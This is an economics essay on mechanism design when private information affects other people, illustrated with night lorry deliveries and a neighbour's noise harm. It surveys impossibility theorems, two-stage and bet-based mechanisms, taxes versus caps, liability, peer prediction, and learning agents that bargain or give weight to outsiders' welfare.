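### Why money cannot fix it

Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) proved in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* that this problem is general. In their model, a group chooses among several alternatives, and each party's information is a list of numbers, one for each alternative's effect on each person. A party's value for an alternative is a weighted sum of everyone's numbers for how that alternative affects that party. Everybody knows the weights and how likely each possible list is, and each party's list is independent of the others'.

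Suppose one party has information that affects someone else but not itself, and a change in this information alone can change how often the efficient rule picks an alternative the party cares about. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that these two conditions are enough to prevent any mechanism from being both efficient and Bayesian incentive compatible, even if the official can bring in unlimited outside money and force everyone to take part. This is a more severe limit than the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, where a subsidy of 1/6 would restore efficiency in the uniform example.

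The proof looks at U(g, h), the payoff that an honest operator expects. If g rises slightly, U rises by that amount times the probability q(g, h) that the activity goes ahead. If h rises, U stays the same, because operators that differ only in h can make the same reports and get the same results from them. So

∂U/∂g = q(g, h) and ∂U/∂h = 0.

For a smooth function, the order of differentiation doesn't matter, which gives

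∂q/∂h = ∂²U/∂h∂g = ∂²U/∂g∂h = 0.

The probability of the activity therefore can't vary with the harm. Jehiel and Moldovanu compare this to the fact that a climber gains the same height by every path up a mountain. The efficient rule, which allows the activity whenever g is above h, would make the change in the operator's payoff depend on the path. Suppose an operator's gain is 0 and its harm is 0.2. If the gain rises to 1, the activity goes ahead once the gain passes 0.2, so the payoff rises by 0.8. Raising the harm to 0.6 then doesn't change the payoff. If the harm rises to 0.6 first, the payoff doesn't change, and raising the gain to 1 then adds only 0.4, because the activity doesn't go ahead until the gain passes 0.6. The operator ends up with the same gain and harm either way, so its payoff can't have risen by both 0.8 and 0.4.

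The same difficulty can arise when every piece of information matters to the party that holds it. In a 1992 example from Eric Maskin, two firms compete for one object. Each firm's value is a private part, which only it enjoys, plus a common part, about which both firms have evidence. Suppose the common part is the sum of the two firms' evidence. A firm will then pay the same amount whether its private part is 6 and its evidence is worth 2, or its private part is 2 and its evidence is worth 6. The object should go to the firm with the larger private part, since the common part is worth the same to both. If the rival's private part is 4, the firm should win in the first case and lose in the second, but no auction can distinguish the two cases.

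### The congruence condition

A party may instead have private information about several alternatives, which affects both its own payoff and other people's under each. Suppose a carrier must send its night lorries down either North Street or South Street, and only the carrier knows how many lorries each route would need. Each lorry earns the carrier $3 on either route and costs the neighbours $1 on North Street or $2 on South Street.

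| | Lorries, North or South | Carrier earns | Total gain | Better street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large carrier | 4 or 6 | 12 or 18 | 8 or 6 | North |
| Small carrier | 1 or 3 | 3 or 9 | 2 or 3 | South |

Both carriers earn $6 more on South Street, so they will choose the same street whatever fee the official sets for each one, unless the fees leave them exactly indifferent. If they choose the same street, one of them will be choosing wrongly.

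Let x₁ and x₂ be the party's information about two alternatives. Let c₁ and c₂ be the effects of a unit of x₁ and x₂ on the party's own payoff, and w₁ and w₂ their effects on everybody's payoffs added together, including the party's own. In the example, c₁ and c₂ are both 3, while w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 1. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of the two alternatives, averaged over what the others might report, the slopes of the party's expected payoff are c₁q₁ and c₂q₂. Equal cross-derivatives then require

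c₁ ∂q₁/∂x₂ = c₂ ∂q₂/∂x₁.

The efficient rule has to satisfy a similar equation. Jehiel and Moldovanu give a short argument for it in their 2005 survey. Imagine a party that cares about everyone's total payoff instead of its own. It would report honestly to the efficient rule without any payments, so the cross-derivatives of the total payoff must be equal too:

w₁ ∂q₁/∂x₂ = w₂ ∂q₂/∂x₁.

When the official sometimes has to choose between these two alternatives, both equations can hold only if

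c₁/c₂ = w₁/w₂.

The congruence condition requires the ratio of the private effect to the total effect of a party's information to be the same for every alternative. In the example, this ratio is 3/2 for North Street and 3 for South Street.

With private values, a party's information affects nobody else's payoff, so c equals w for every alternative and the condition always holds. This is why the VCG mechanism works for residents who know their own losses. The condition also holds if a party's information affects everyone equally. Otherwise it holds only by coincidence, because the values of c and w that satisfy it have measure zero, like the points on a single line in a plane. For example, the condition would hold if a lorry did $1 of harm on both streets, but not if it did $1.01 on one and $1 on the other.

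But the theorem rules out only perfect efficiency. If the harms were $1 and $1.01, a carrier that pays no charge would choose the wrong street only when the two streets were almost equally good, so the loss would be small. The theorem should therefore concern designers most when the private and social effects of some information differ widely, as with the noise of a lorry that is cheap to run.

### What a single number allows

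The right decision is easier to reach when a single number captures everything a party knows, because there are no cross-derivatives to match. Suppose an operator privately knows the size s of its night operation, which lies between 0 and 40. Its gain is 40 + s dollars a night and the resident's loss is 50 + s/2. The gain exceeds the loss when s is above 20, which is also when the gain exceeds 60. A charge of 60 dollars a night therefore leads the operator to run the operation only when its gain exceeds the resident's loss.

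The charge equals the harm done at the size at which the operation just becomes worthwhile, so an operator with s = 40 does 70 of harm but pays 60. If the official instead charged each operator for the harm implied by its report, operators would understate their size.

Now suppose the loss is 20 + 2s, so the harm grows faster than the gain. Only operations with s below 20 are now worthwhile, but large operators gain the most and are the most willing to pay, so any charge that admits small operators admits large ones too. If s is equally likely to take any value in its range, the official can do no better than allow every operation or none, and both give an average total gain of 0. If the official knew s, the average could be 5.

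Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that an efficient mechanism exists if whatever raises a party's private preference for one alternative over another also raises the total gain from choosing it. This condition is an inequality, so it usually still holds after small changes in the numbers. The official has to know how gains and harms depend on s, but not how likely each value of s is, and the parties' information may be correlated. The mechanism assumes that one number can describe a party's private information, but a carrier usually knows its costs, its routes and its engines, which may not vary together.

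When several numbers matter, even the second-best mechanism can be hard to find. In the example with the charge of 1/2, it was enough to ignore h, but with more than two alternatives there may be no such shortcut. *The Design of an Efficient Private Industry* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2003) studies a government that can license one or two producers when each firm privately knows its fixed and marginal costs. If only one firm's costs are private, any mechanism amounts to a price list, with one fee for a monopoly and another for a share of the market. The firm picks the monopoly when its extra profit exceeds the difference between the fees. A monopoly is efficient when that extra profit exceeds what consumers and the other firm would gain from having two producers, and this gain changes with the firm's own costs. A single difference in fees generally can't match it, so the industry is too concentrated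 for some costs and too competitive for others.

### Settling the bill after the event

The resident doesn't know her loss when the parties make the decision, but she may know it afterwards. Claudio Mezzetti (2004) used this to design a two-stage mechanism, which Jehiel and Moldovanu describe in both later papers. The parties first report what they know, and the official carries out the best decision for those reports. Once each party has experienced the result, it reports its actual payoff, and the official calculates VCG payments from these later reports.

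In the uniform example, the operator reports g and h, and the activity goes ahead if g is larger. The resident later reports her loss, and the operator pays that amount. If she is honest, the operator ends up with g − h, which is also the total gain, so it wants the activity exactly when the activity is worthwhile. The average total gain rises from 1/8 to 1/6. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that payments depend only on what the parties knew before the decision.

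The mechanism relies heavily on the resident's honesty. If she receives the payment, she will exaggerate her loss. If the money goes to the city, her report doesn't affect her finances, so she has no reason to prefer the true figure to any other. Jehiel and Moldovanu call her incentive to be truthful "virtually non-existent" and add that a malicious party could use its report to hurt a competitor. Ordinary VCG doesn't have this weakness, because a false report there can change the decision.

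The benefit disappears if the operator expects the resident to misreport her loss by a factor of two. If it expects her to double the loss, it will go ahead only when g is above 2h. If it expects her to halve it, it will go ahead too often. In both cases the average total gain falls back to 1/8, which the fixed charge achieves without asking her anything.

The official could compensate the resident without rewarding exaggeration by charging the operator the loss that the resident reports and paying the resident the loss that the operator predicted. If both are honest, the two amounts are equal, so the resident is fully compensated and the budget balances. But neither party's figure affects what that party pays or receives, except that the operator's prediction also determines whether the activity goes ahead. The two could therefore agree that the operator will predict a large loss and the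 resident will report none, then share the money the official pays out.

*A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations* modifies Mezzetti's mechanism so that honesty in the second stage is strictly better than lying, provided the others are honest too. For example, a designer might create such an incentive by charging the resident a small fine whenever her reported loss differs from the operator's prediction. If she trusts the operator, her best report is her true loss. But if she can see that the operator predicted 0.1 and she lost 0.9, she can avoid the fine by reporting 0.1, so the official would have to keep the prediction secret until she has reported.

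Delay is also a problem. Jehiel and Moldovanu consider a used car whose price the buyer and seller settle after the buyer has driven it for a year. The buyer's opinion of the car is subjective, and its condition depends partly on how the buyer treated it. The parties may also try to renegotiate before the bill arrives. These objections seem less serious for night deliveries, where a resident knows by morning how she slept, than for damage that takes years to appear.

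Voluntary participation is also hard to guarantee when both sides start with relevant information. Kunimoto and Zhang (2020), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, give an example of a sale in which a general version of Mezzetti's mechanism is efficient and truthful but never guarantees that both traders want to take part.

### Making the operator bet on its claim

The impossibility theorem also assumes that each party's information is independent of the others'. Suppose the lorries will do harm of either 0.2 or 0.8, and a friend on the carrier's other route has told a resident whether the lorries are quiet. The tip is right three times in four. It is too unreliable to establish the harm on its own, but the official can use it to test the operator.

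An operator that reports loud lorries may run them for a charge of 0.8. An operator that reports quiet lorries is charged only 0.2 but must also accept a bet, which the official settles whether or not the lorries run. The operator receives 0.30 if the resident's tip says "quiet" and pays 0.90 if it says "loud". For an honest operator, the bet is worth

(3/4)(0.30) − (1/4)(0.90) = 0.

For an operator that has loud lorries and lies about them, it is worth

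(1/4)(0.30) − (3/4)(0.90) = −0.60.

The lie saves at most 0.60 on the charge, so it is no longer profitable, and the decision can be efficient. The harm still doesn't directly affect the operator's payoff, but it now changes the operator's chance of winning the bet.

The idea comes from Cremer and McLean's (1988) *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, which showed when a seller can use bidders' information about one another to earn as much as if it knew what each would pay. Their method depends on finding lotteries with suitable odds. Jehiel and Moldovanu point out that it can't be applied directly here, because it starts from an efficient and truthful mechanism, and none exists when one party's complex information affects others. They describe a substitute based on work by Johnson and colleagues. A party states the probability of each report that another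 party might make, and receives a payment proportional to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual report. It does best on average by stating its true beliefs. If each type of party has different beliefs, the official can work out the type from the stated probabilities.

The bets must be very large when the correlation is weak. If the tip were right only 51% of the time, the operator would have to receive 14.70 or pay 15.30 to make lying equally costly, although the activity can't earn it more than 1. Many operators couldn't pay that much, and others would refuse the risk. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions (2003)* cites a proof by Robert that full extraction fails if bidders have limited liability or dislike risk. The survey notes that with any limit on payments, the impossibility result holds again once the parties' information is close enough to independent.

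The official also has to know how often the tip is right. Suppose it is right 60% of the time but the official believes it is right 75% of the time. An honest operator then loses an average of 0.18 on the bet, so one with quiet lorries and a gain of 0.3 does better to call them loud and not run them. A lying operator loses only 0.42 on the bet, so one with loud lorries and a gain of 0.7 will call them quiet and run them, which destroys 0.1 of value.

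Even with correct odds, the method works only if the operator's beliefs reveal the harm. An operator with quiet lorries might think that the resident's friend has confused two models. It would then expect the tip to be "loud" three times in four, just as an operator with loud lorries does, and no bet on the tip could separate them. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, argue that this is the usual situation. They attribute the earlier optimism to a special choice of which beliefs to consider. In a broader family that includes mixtures of those beliefs, full extraction typically fails if there is even one case in which people's beliefs don't determine their preferences.

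Correlation is more useful when several parties know nearly the same thing. In *Informational size and two-stage mechanisms*, McLean and Postlewaite study parties that are "informationally small", which roughly means that each one's information adds little to what the others already know. Small changes to VCG are then enough to restore honesty. Their mechanism first collects the information that affects other parties' values and reveals it to everyone. Each party can then work out its own value, and an ordinary VCG mechanism chooses the outcome and sets the payments. McLean and Postlewaite (2023) build a similar mechanism for matching buyers with sellers when one match can harm others. If ten carriers all ran the same model of lorry, an official could ask each of them how noisy it is, and no single carrier could shift the estimate much. But if only one carrier knew how noisy its lorries were,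 its answer could shift the estimate a lot.

### Honesty that doesn't depend on beliefs

Wrong beliefs can ruin a mechanism, so a cautious designer might want honesty to be each party's best choice even after it learns everything the others know, as long as the others report truthfully. Economists call such a mechanism ex post incentive compatible. This property is the natural counterpart of dominant strategies when one party's value depends on another's information.

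*The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) proved that this demand is nearly impossible to meet. If at least two parties have information with two or more dimensions, then for almost all preferences the only deterministic rules that meet it are constant, meaning that they choose the same alternative whatever anyone reports. This holds whatever the designer's goal, so giving up efficiency doesn't help.

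The reason is that both parties must prefer the alternative the rule chooses. Suppose two firms are deciding between day and night deliveries. Once one firm has reported, the other effectively faces a fixed difference in price between day and night, and it must prefer night exactly when the rule chooses night. The same is true with the roles reversed, so both firms must switch from day to night at the same combinations of information. If the first firm's information changes in a way that leaves it indifferent between day and night, the second firm must stay indifferent too. The second firm's price can adjust to the first firm's report but not to its own, so no single adjustment is right in every case if the effect of the first firm's information on the second also depends on what the second firm knows. In one of the survey's examples, a rule that doesn't always choose the same alternative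 can work only if the strength of this interaction under one alternative, relative to the other alternative, is identical for both parties.

Non-constant rules are still possible in some important cases. One is when only one party acts strategically. For some ranges of preferences, they are also possible if every party's information is one-dimensional, or if only one party's information has several dimensions. A version of VCG also works if each party's value is the sum of a part that depends on its own information and a part that depends on the others'. However, it maximises only the sum of the parts that depend on each party's own information. It would count the warehouse's gain and the residents' known dislike of lorries, but leave out what the carrier knows about its engines.

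Bikhchandani shows that the result depends on externalities. When people care only about the goods they receive, some non-constant rules can pass the test. The survey describes his rule for a single object as very inefficient, however, because it often leaves the object unsold. *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2007) uses a weaker test, which requires each party's behaviour to be best given only what the mechanism reveals about the others, and gives an example in which a rule can pass it.

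The charge of 1/2 passes the strict version. The operator's gain doesn't depend on what other people know, so learning it would never change the operator's choice. The charge doesn't vary with the actual harm, but its incentives don't rely on the resident's honesty, a large bet or anyone's beliefs. The official needs only a good estimate of the average harm.

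## What if no one in the negotiation can observe the harm?

An official can set a charge at the average harm only if someone knows the harm exists. Suppose a third resident lives around the corner from the loading bay. Night deliveries would do her $25 of harm a night, but nobody has told her about the talks, and none of the four parties in them knows that the noise reaches her house. Even though all four report honestly, VCG selects night deliveries, because their gains of $90 exceed their losses of $75. The four gain $15 between them and she loses $25, for a net loss of $10.

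If she had taken part, the reported losses would have been 100 and the lorries would have stayed in the daytime. She would have paid 15, the amount the others would have gained without her, and still been 10 better off than with the noise.

As with the exhaust in the playground, changing the payment formula can't correct the mistake, because payments can depend only on what the parties report and what somebody measures before or after the deal. The protocol that Ng and colleagues propose for societies of learning agents has the same problem. It charges each agent for the social cost of the chosen action at every step, but it calculates that cost from the valuations the agents submit, which leaves out anyone without an agent.

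### Which way the deals err

If the signatories together gain G and outsiders lose H, the deal goes ahead when G is above 0, although it should go ahead only when G is above H. The only errors are therefore harmful deals that go ahead when they should not. When outsiders would benefit, too few deals go ahead.

Better bargaining between the insiders can then make the total outcome worse. In the uniform example, suppose an outsider loses 0.3 every time the activity goes ahead. After subtracting that loss, an efficient mechanism for the operator and the resident produces an average total gain of 0.017. The second-best mechanism, which blocks every deal worth less than 1/4 to the two of them, produces 0.056, and the best possible rule produces 0.057. The efficient mechanism does worse because each extra deal it completes is worth less than 1/4 to the insiders, while the outsider loses 0.3.

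Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, studies a less obvious reason for the same error. One party, here called the proposer, publicly offers contracts to several others, whose payoffs depend on one another's contracts as well as their own. The proposer has to give each of them at least what that party would get by refusing while the rest sign. Its profit is therefore

(the total gain of everyone involved) − (the sum of what each would get by refusing).

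If the contracts that others sign don't affect refusers, the payoff from refusing is fixed and the proposer picks the efficient contracts. If the contracts harm refusers, the proposer gains from signing more of them, because refusing becomes less attractive.

For example, suppose a city lets a carrier run one night lorry down a street for each household there that signs a consent form. There are three households, and each lorry earns the carrier 20 and costs every household 10, for a net loss of 10. Signing adds one lorry, which costs the signer 10, so a household will accept an offer of 11 whatever its neighbours do. All three sign, the carrier makes 60 − 33 = 27, and each household ends up 19 worse off than if nobody had signed. If each lorry instead cost the household that signed for it 30 and the others nothing, nobody would sign for less than 30. The carrier earns only 20 per lorry,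 so it would run none. The total harm per lorry is the same in both cases, but in the first, two thirds of it falls on households that didn't sign for that lorry.

Segal proves the general result for cases where the total gain depends only on the total amount of trade and everyone trades in the same increments. When trade harms those who stay out, there is then either too much of it or the right amount; when it benefits them, there is either too little or the right amount. Creditors of a struggling firm, for instance, agree to too little debt relief because each does better if the others forgive what the firm owes them. When the total gain also depends on who trades how much, the direction can reverse. In one of the paper's examples, the proposer trades too much although trade benefits those who stay out.

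When the proposer makes its offers in secret, signatories can also harm one another. In Segal's example, a supplier sells to two shops, costs are zero, and the shop price is 1 minus the total quantity. The three firms' joint profit is highest when the total is 1/2. But if the first shop has already bought 1/4, the supplier and the second shop earn more by trading 3/8 than by trading 1/4, and this hurts the first shop by lowering the shop price from 1/2 to 3/8. Segal calls this inefficient, counting only the contracting parties' gains, although shoppers, who have no contract, pay less. In a footnote, Segal accepts that this notion of efficiency has no normative appeal when contracts affect people outside them.

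### Someone to speak for the absent

The most direct remedy is to appoint a representative to report the third resident's loss. The representative doesn't need an exact figure, because any report above 15 keeps the lorries in the daytime. But somebody has to know that the resident exists, and the official has to find a representative with a reason to report her loss honestly.

VCG gives her that reason because she bears both the noise and the charge. A representative who pays the charge of 15 personally, and isn't affected by the noise, does best by reporting no harm. If the city pays the charge, the representative has no financial reason to prefer any figure. A fee for each successful objection would lead to too many objections. The incentives would be right if the representative received a tenth of her gain and paid a tenth of the charge, which is 2.50 less 1.50 here. But the official paying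 that share would have to measure her gain, and an official who could do that wouldn't need a representative.

The firms may also try to bribe the representative. If the representative doesn't object, each firm gains 15 under VCG, so together they could offer up to 30 for silence about a loss of 25. In practice, representation has to rely on professional duty, elections or the threat of dismissal.

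Ng and colleagues describe a shared resource, such as a fishery, as an "agent" that can take no actions and whose reward depends on how much the others consume. Such an agent could serve as an artificial representative, submitting valuations like any other. It would be harder to bribe than a person, but someone would still have to write its reward function, which means estimating how much the harm matters.

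### A price set in advance

The official can instead add an estimated harm to the reported losses. An estimate of 25 leads to the right decision whenever her true loss is above 15. If the official knows only that her loss is equally likely to be 0 or 50, adding 25 stops the lorries in both cases, and the average total gain is 0 instead of −10. An official who knew her true loss could raise the average to 7.50 by allowing the lorries only when her loss is 0.

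A flat charge gives the carrier no reason to reduce the noise. If quieter tyres cost 2 a night and spared the third resident completely, the deal would be worth 13 to everyone together, but the carrier would still owe 25. A charge based on the lorry's decibel rating would reward the carrier for fitting them, provided the rating tracks the noise in her bedroom.

When the amount of activity can vary, setting the right tax requires more knowledge. *The Quiet Hand of Regulation* (Andrei and Garlappi, 2025) derives the best uniform tax for a large group whose combined activity affects everyone. To set it, the official has to know how the outcome's value to society changes with total activity, how quickly the participants' costs rise, how much they benefit on average and what conditions to expect. Setting the best tradable cap on total activity requires the same knowledge.

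Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that the choice between a tax and a cap matters when the official is unsure of these figures. Suppose that with each lorry added per week, the gain from one more falls by 4 and the harm from one more rises by 1, and that every lorry is worth 10 more than the official expected. The ideal number is then 2 higher than planned. A cap keeps those two lorries out and wastes 10. A tax lets in 2.5 extra lorries, half a lorry too many, and wastes only about 0.6. If the harm instead rises by 4 and the gain falls by 1, the cap still wastes 10, but the tax lets in ten extra lorries, eight too many, and wastes 160. A tax is therefore safer when the gain from one more lorry changes faster than the harm, and a cap is safer in the opposite case.

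### Paying afterwards

Under liability, the harm is measured after it happens instead of being estimated beforehand. If the carrier has to pay 25 for every night it wakes the third resident, it will deduct 25 from its gain and report 5 instead of 30. The reported total then becomes 60 + 5 − 75 = −10, and the lorries stay in the daytime. The third resident therefore influences the decision without taking part in the negotiation. Liability also gives the carrier a reason to find out how far the noise travels and to buy the quieter tyres.

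If the authorities trace the disturbance to the carrier only one time in five, the payment has to be 125, because 125 × 1/5 = 25. This remedy fails if the carrier can't pay enough. If it has only 60 to lose, the expected penalty is only 12, so it reports 18 and the harmful deal goes ahead. Any carrier with less than 75 would make the same choice.

The official also has to know the chance of detection. If it is really one in ten, a penalty of 125 costs the carrier 12.50 on average, again too little to stop the deal. A carrier that can halve the chance of detection, for example by covering its number plates, would pay up to 12.50 a night to do so. If the third resident receives the full 125, she has a strong motive to claim a disturbance that didn't happen, as in Mezzetti's mechanism. If she receives only her actual loss when the authorities detect a disturbance, she gets back 5 of her 25 on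 average.

A bond solves the problem of a carrier that can't pay. The carrier deposits 125 for each night of deliveries and gets it back if no harm comes to light within a set period. If the carrier could earn 5% a year more on the money elsewhere, each deposit costs it 6.25 for every year the official holds the money. This is bearable if residents complain within months. But if the harm could take three years to appear, the deposit costs 18.75, and the bond would block a deal worth 15 to the four parties even if the deal harmed nobody else.

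Insurance ties up less money, because one insurer can back many carriers with the same capital. The insurer also has a reason to estimate the harm well, since it loses money if it charges too little and loses customers if it charges too much. But a carrier with only 60 to lose expects to pay 12 a night without insurance, so it won't buy a policy for 25 unless the law requires it. Once insured, the carrier has little reason to be careful unless the insurer inspects its lorries or raises its premium after claims. If all the carriers cause the same unexpected damage at once, the insurer may go bankrupt too.

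### Witnesses without a known truth

Sometimes several people notice the harm but no official can check who is right. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, pays witnesses according to how well their reports predict one another's.

Suppose lorries would be loud around the corner on half of all nights. Two neighbours there each judge the noise correctly three times in four, and their errors are independent. If one hears loud lorries, the other does too with probability

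(3/4)² + (1/4)² = 5/8.

If the official pays each neighbour 8 when their reports match, a neighbour whose counterpart is honest expects 5 from reporting honestly and 3 from reporting the opposite, so honesty is an equilibrium. Always reporting "loud" is also an equilibrium, and it earns each neighbour 8 without either having to listen. The official then learns nothing from their reports.

In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh suggested a correction that also penalises witnesses when their reports on different questions match. For example, the official could pay 8 when two reports about the same night match, and deduct 8 when two reports about different nights match. Always reporting "loud" now earns 8 − 8 = 0. Honest neighbours match half the time across different nights, so they earn 5 − 4 = 1. But the neighbours could agree to report "loud" on even dates and "quiet" on odd ones. Their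 reports would then always match for the same night and match half the time for different nights, earning them 8 − 4 = 4. This earns more than honesty because the payments reward any shared signal, and neighbours can agree on the date more easily than on the noise.

Occasional measurement is more reliable. Suppose the official uses an accurate meter to check one night in ten, chosen after the reports are in, and pays 80 for a report that matches the reading. An honest neighbour then earns 6 on average, and one who bases reports on the calendar earns 4. Both schemes assume that the witnesses have no stake in the decision, but a neighbour who would lose 25 a night has much more to gain from stopping the lorries than from either payment.

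### Harm that becomes clearer with experience

The third resident might not know how much night deliveries would harm her until after they begin. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) asks whether Coase's bargaining still works when both sides have to learn their own payoffs. In its model, an upstream player and a downstream player each choose one of K actions in every round. The upstream player's average payoff depends only on its own action, while the downstream player's depends on both. Neither knows these averages at first. The paper measures success by welfare regret, the total shortfall in welfare over T rounds compared with the best pair of actions.

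Without payments, learning doesn't help when the upstream player's favourite action is not part of the best pair of actions. The upstream player learns to choose its favourite almost always, so the regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. A carrier whose habit destroys 10 units of value a night will have destroyed about 10,000 after a thousand nights, however well the resident adapts.

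The remedy lets the downstream player pay the upstream player to take a particular action. The payment must at least cover what the upstream player loses by switching from its favourite action, and the downstream player has to discover that amount. For each action, the downstream player's algorithm offers the same payment for a long batch of rounds, counts the refusals, and then raises or lowers the offer, halving the range of possible prices each time. Once it has a price for every action, it adds a small margin and uses a standard learning method to find the best combination of the two players' actions, counting the payments as costs. If both players use standard learning methods, regret over T rounds grows only about as fast as T to the power 3/4. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, though halving it takes roughly sixteen times as many rounds.

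Scheid and colleagues report that in a simulation with ten actions and five million rounds, the payments moved the upstream firm from the output it preferred to the socially best one. With two possible actions, a horizon of 10,000 rounds and the settings behind the 3/4 result, the search for prices can take 8,000 rounds. That is about 22 years for people who interact once a night, but a little over two hours for programs that interact once a second.

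The guarantee holds only if the downstream player sees its own losses and the other player's action, can afford the payments and has a bound on how quickly the other player learns. More importantly, the upstream player has to respond to each offer roughly according to its immediate interest. A shrewd carrier would instead refuse low offers during the search to make its price look higher. Such bluffing prevents efficient bargaining in the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, but the model's assumptions exclude it. Scheid and colleagues cite a study of Danish waterworks that negotiated with farmers over pollution, which found that Coase's prediction failed and examined strategic behaviour and unequal information as causes.

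*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) extends the approach to harm that accumulates. It uses a Markov decision process, in which each action affects both the current payoffs and the state for the next decision. One party acts, and the other offers payments that can depend on the state. The second party again first searches for the smallest payment that works, now for every action in every state, and then learns which actions to pay for. Helou proves that welfare regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

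It assumes that the acting party learns well under any sequence of payments, that the paying party observes its own losses, and that exploration keeps returning to every state. The last assumption excludes irreversible harms, which are the most worrying. If an action can permanently ruin an aquifer, no algorithm can try it repeatedly to learn what preventing it would cost.

In Helou's simpler simulation, an agent moves along a line and can go fast and pollute, go slowly and pollute less, or take a detour that reduces the accumulated pollution. Without payments, the agent mostly went fast. A fixed subsidy for the detour increased average welfare and reduced pollution. But the designer set the subsidy to offset the agent's cost of cleaning up, so the simulation didn't test whether the second party could discover that cost.

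When several agents affect one another, Ng and colleagues have each agent submit a value for every joint action at every step. That value includes the rewards the agent expects later, minus the charges it expects to pay. If every agent knows exactly how the environment works, each does best by reporting honestly when the others do. If all valuations are also non-negative, no agent loses by taking part. This last guarantee doesn't cover a resident who can only lose from lorries, because that resident's valuations would be negative.

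Real agents don't know how their environment works. The survey suggests that each agent keep a weighted mixture of possible models and shift the weight towards those that predict well. The mixture approaches the truth quickly if it contains a good enough model. However, the proofs of honesty and participation assume full knowledge, so they don't automatically apply to agents that are still learning.

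An agent can also miss harm that falls beyond its planning horizon. In one of the survey's examples, an agent that can see 50 steps ahead assigns no value to a treasure 100 steps away. Likewise, a resident's agent that plans a month ahead would report no loss from damage that appears after a year. The mechanism would then choose wrongly even though the agent reported its valuation honestly.

### Coasean transfers

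Andrei and Garlappi propose a scheme that requires no reports at all. They consider a very large number of agents, each with private information about its own costs and about conditions that affect everyone. The agents act, and everyone then observes an overall outcome Ω. An agent that chose aᵢ when the average was A receives

(aᵢ − A) × p(Ω),

where p(Ω) is the value to society of a little more activity at the observed outcome. The price is positive for a helpful activity, such as investment in cybersecurity, and negative for a harmful one.

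Suppose hundreds of carriers each decide how many lorries to send out at night, and sensors record the city's total noise. If the night turns out so loud that one more lorry would do $3 of harm, a carrier that ran 12 lorries when the average was 10 pays $6, and one that ran 7 receives $9. If one more lorry would do only $1 of harm, the first carrier pays $2 and the second receives $3. The carriers' differences from the average sum to zero, so the budget always balances.

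Each carrier deciding whether to send an extra lorry expects to pay for the harm it will do. A carrier that knows the wind will blow the noise towards houses expects a high price and sends fewer lorries, without telling anyone why. Andrei and Garlappi prove that the outcome is the best possible when everyone acts on their own information and nobody shares it. This outcome is usually better than any fixed tax or cap can achieve, but worse than what an official who knew everything could achieve. The scheme requires no information about the carriers' costs or beliefs.

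The scheme needs a reliable public measure of the outcome. The harm has to depend only on that measure, and the official has to know how much each level of it matters. Here, the sensors have to cover the street around the corner, and the price has to include the third resident's 25. The scheme doesn't have to collect what the carriers know, but somebody still has to value the harm. It also doesn't compensate the residents, because the money only circulates among the carriers.

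The scheme depends just as much on having many agents. A single carrier would always match the average, so it would never pay anything. With two carriers, adding a lorry raises the average by half a lorry, so its owner pays only half the price. Scaling up the price would correct this, but each carrier could still influence the noise level and therefore the price itself. Andrei and Garlappi do not analyse small groups, so the scheme might suit a city's whole delivery fleet but not the talks at one loading bay.

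They also find that uncertainty and disagreement make the agents respond more strongly to changing conditions. An agent that distrusts the others' information expects them to react too little, so it reacts more itself. In one parameter setting, complete distrust makes the group's response 50% stronger. The stronger response is not obviously an advantage, because the group will overreact if the others' information is good.

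The claim of political support is weaker than it first appears. Andrei and Garlappi prove that every agent voting before it receives its private information would prefer their scheme to one based on public information alone. The proof counts each agent's private payoff and the outcome's value to society, but not the transfers. A carrier that knows it will always run more lorries than average also knows that it will always pay. It would also pay under a tax with equally shared revenue, so the omission may not change many votes. The analysis does include the transfers once agents have their information, and those that expect the price to move against them may then oppose the scheme.

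The paper's other example is a race between firms that invest in AI to take customers from one another. A firm that invests more than average pays, and one that invests less receives money. The official would have to know how much of the investment is wasteful, and that seems harder to measure than noise.

### Agents that care about outsiders

All the remedies so far change what the agents have to report or pay but leave their aims unchanged. A principal or a developer could instead build an agent that gives some weight to the welfare of people outside the deal. This is most useful where payments can't be tied to the harm.

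In the uniform example where only the operator knew the harm, no payment rule could make use of that knowledge, because h didn't appear in the operator's payoff. Suppose now that the operator's agent counts each unit of harm to others as w units of its own loss. It goes ahead when

g > wh + t,

where t is the official's charge. The best charge is (1 − w)/2, and the average total gain is

1/6 − (1 − w)²/24.

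This rises from 1/8 when w is 0 to the efficient 1/6 when w is 1. A weight of only 1/2 closes three quarters of the gap, so even modest concern for outsiders can be valuable. But the official has to know the weight to set the right charge.

Agents that care about third parties can still miss a harm they don't know about. If no agent suspects that the noise reaches the third resident, each will count the harm to that resident as zero. But an agent may notice things that nobody asked it to report, such as a house on the map behind the loading bay. An agent with some concern for the occupant has a reason to check whether the deal would harm them, while a selfish agent has no reason to mention the house.

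The weights also have to suit the mechanism. In the four-party talks, if only the carrier's agent considers the third resident, it needs a weight above 0.6 to stop the deal, since 0.6 × 25 = 15. If both firms' agents give her full weight, the mechanism counts her loss as 50 and would block a deal worth 40 to the four parties, even though she would lose only 25. Counting people who already report for themselves causes a similar error. If the carrier's agent deducts the first two residents' losses of 75 from its gain, the mechanism counts those losses twice and rejects even the original deal, which is worth 15 to the four parties. Concern for others therefore works best when it covers only the people the mechanism leaves out, and when the agents know who else is counting them.

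Competition makes such concern hard to sustain. Suppose the warehouse can choose among five carriers, and a careful agent declines night work that would do more harm than good. The third resident sleeps only if all five decline, which happens 59% of the time if each carrier independently has a 90% chance of using a careful agent. Otherwise, the careful carriers lose the contract and the night work still keeps her awake. Each carrier's principal can see this, and so has a reason to switch to a less careful agent or instruct the existing one to ignore outsiders.

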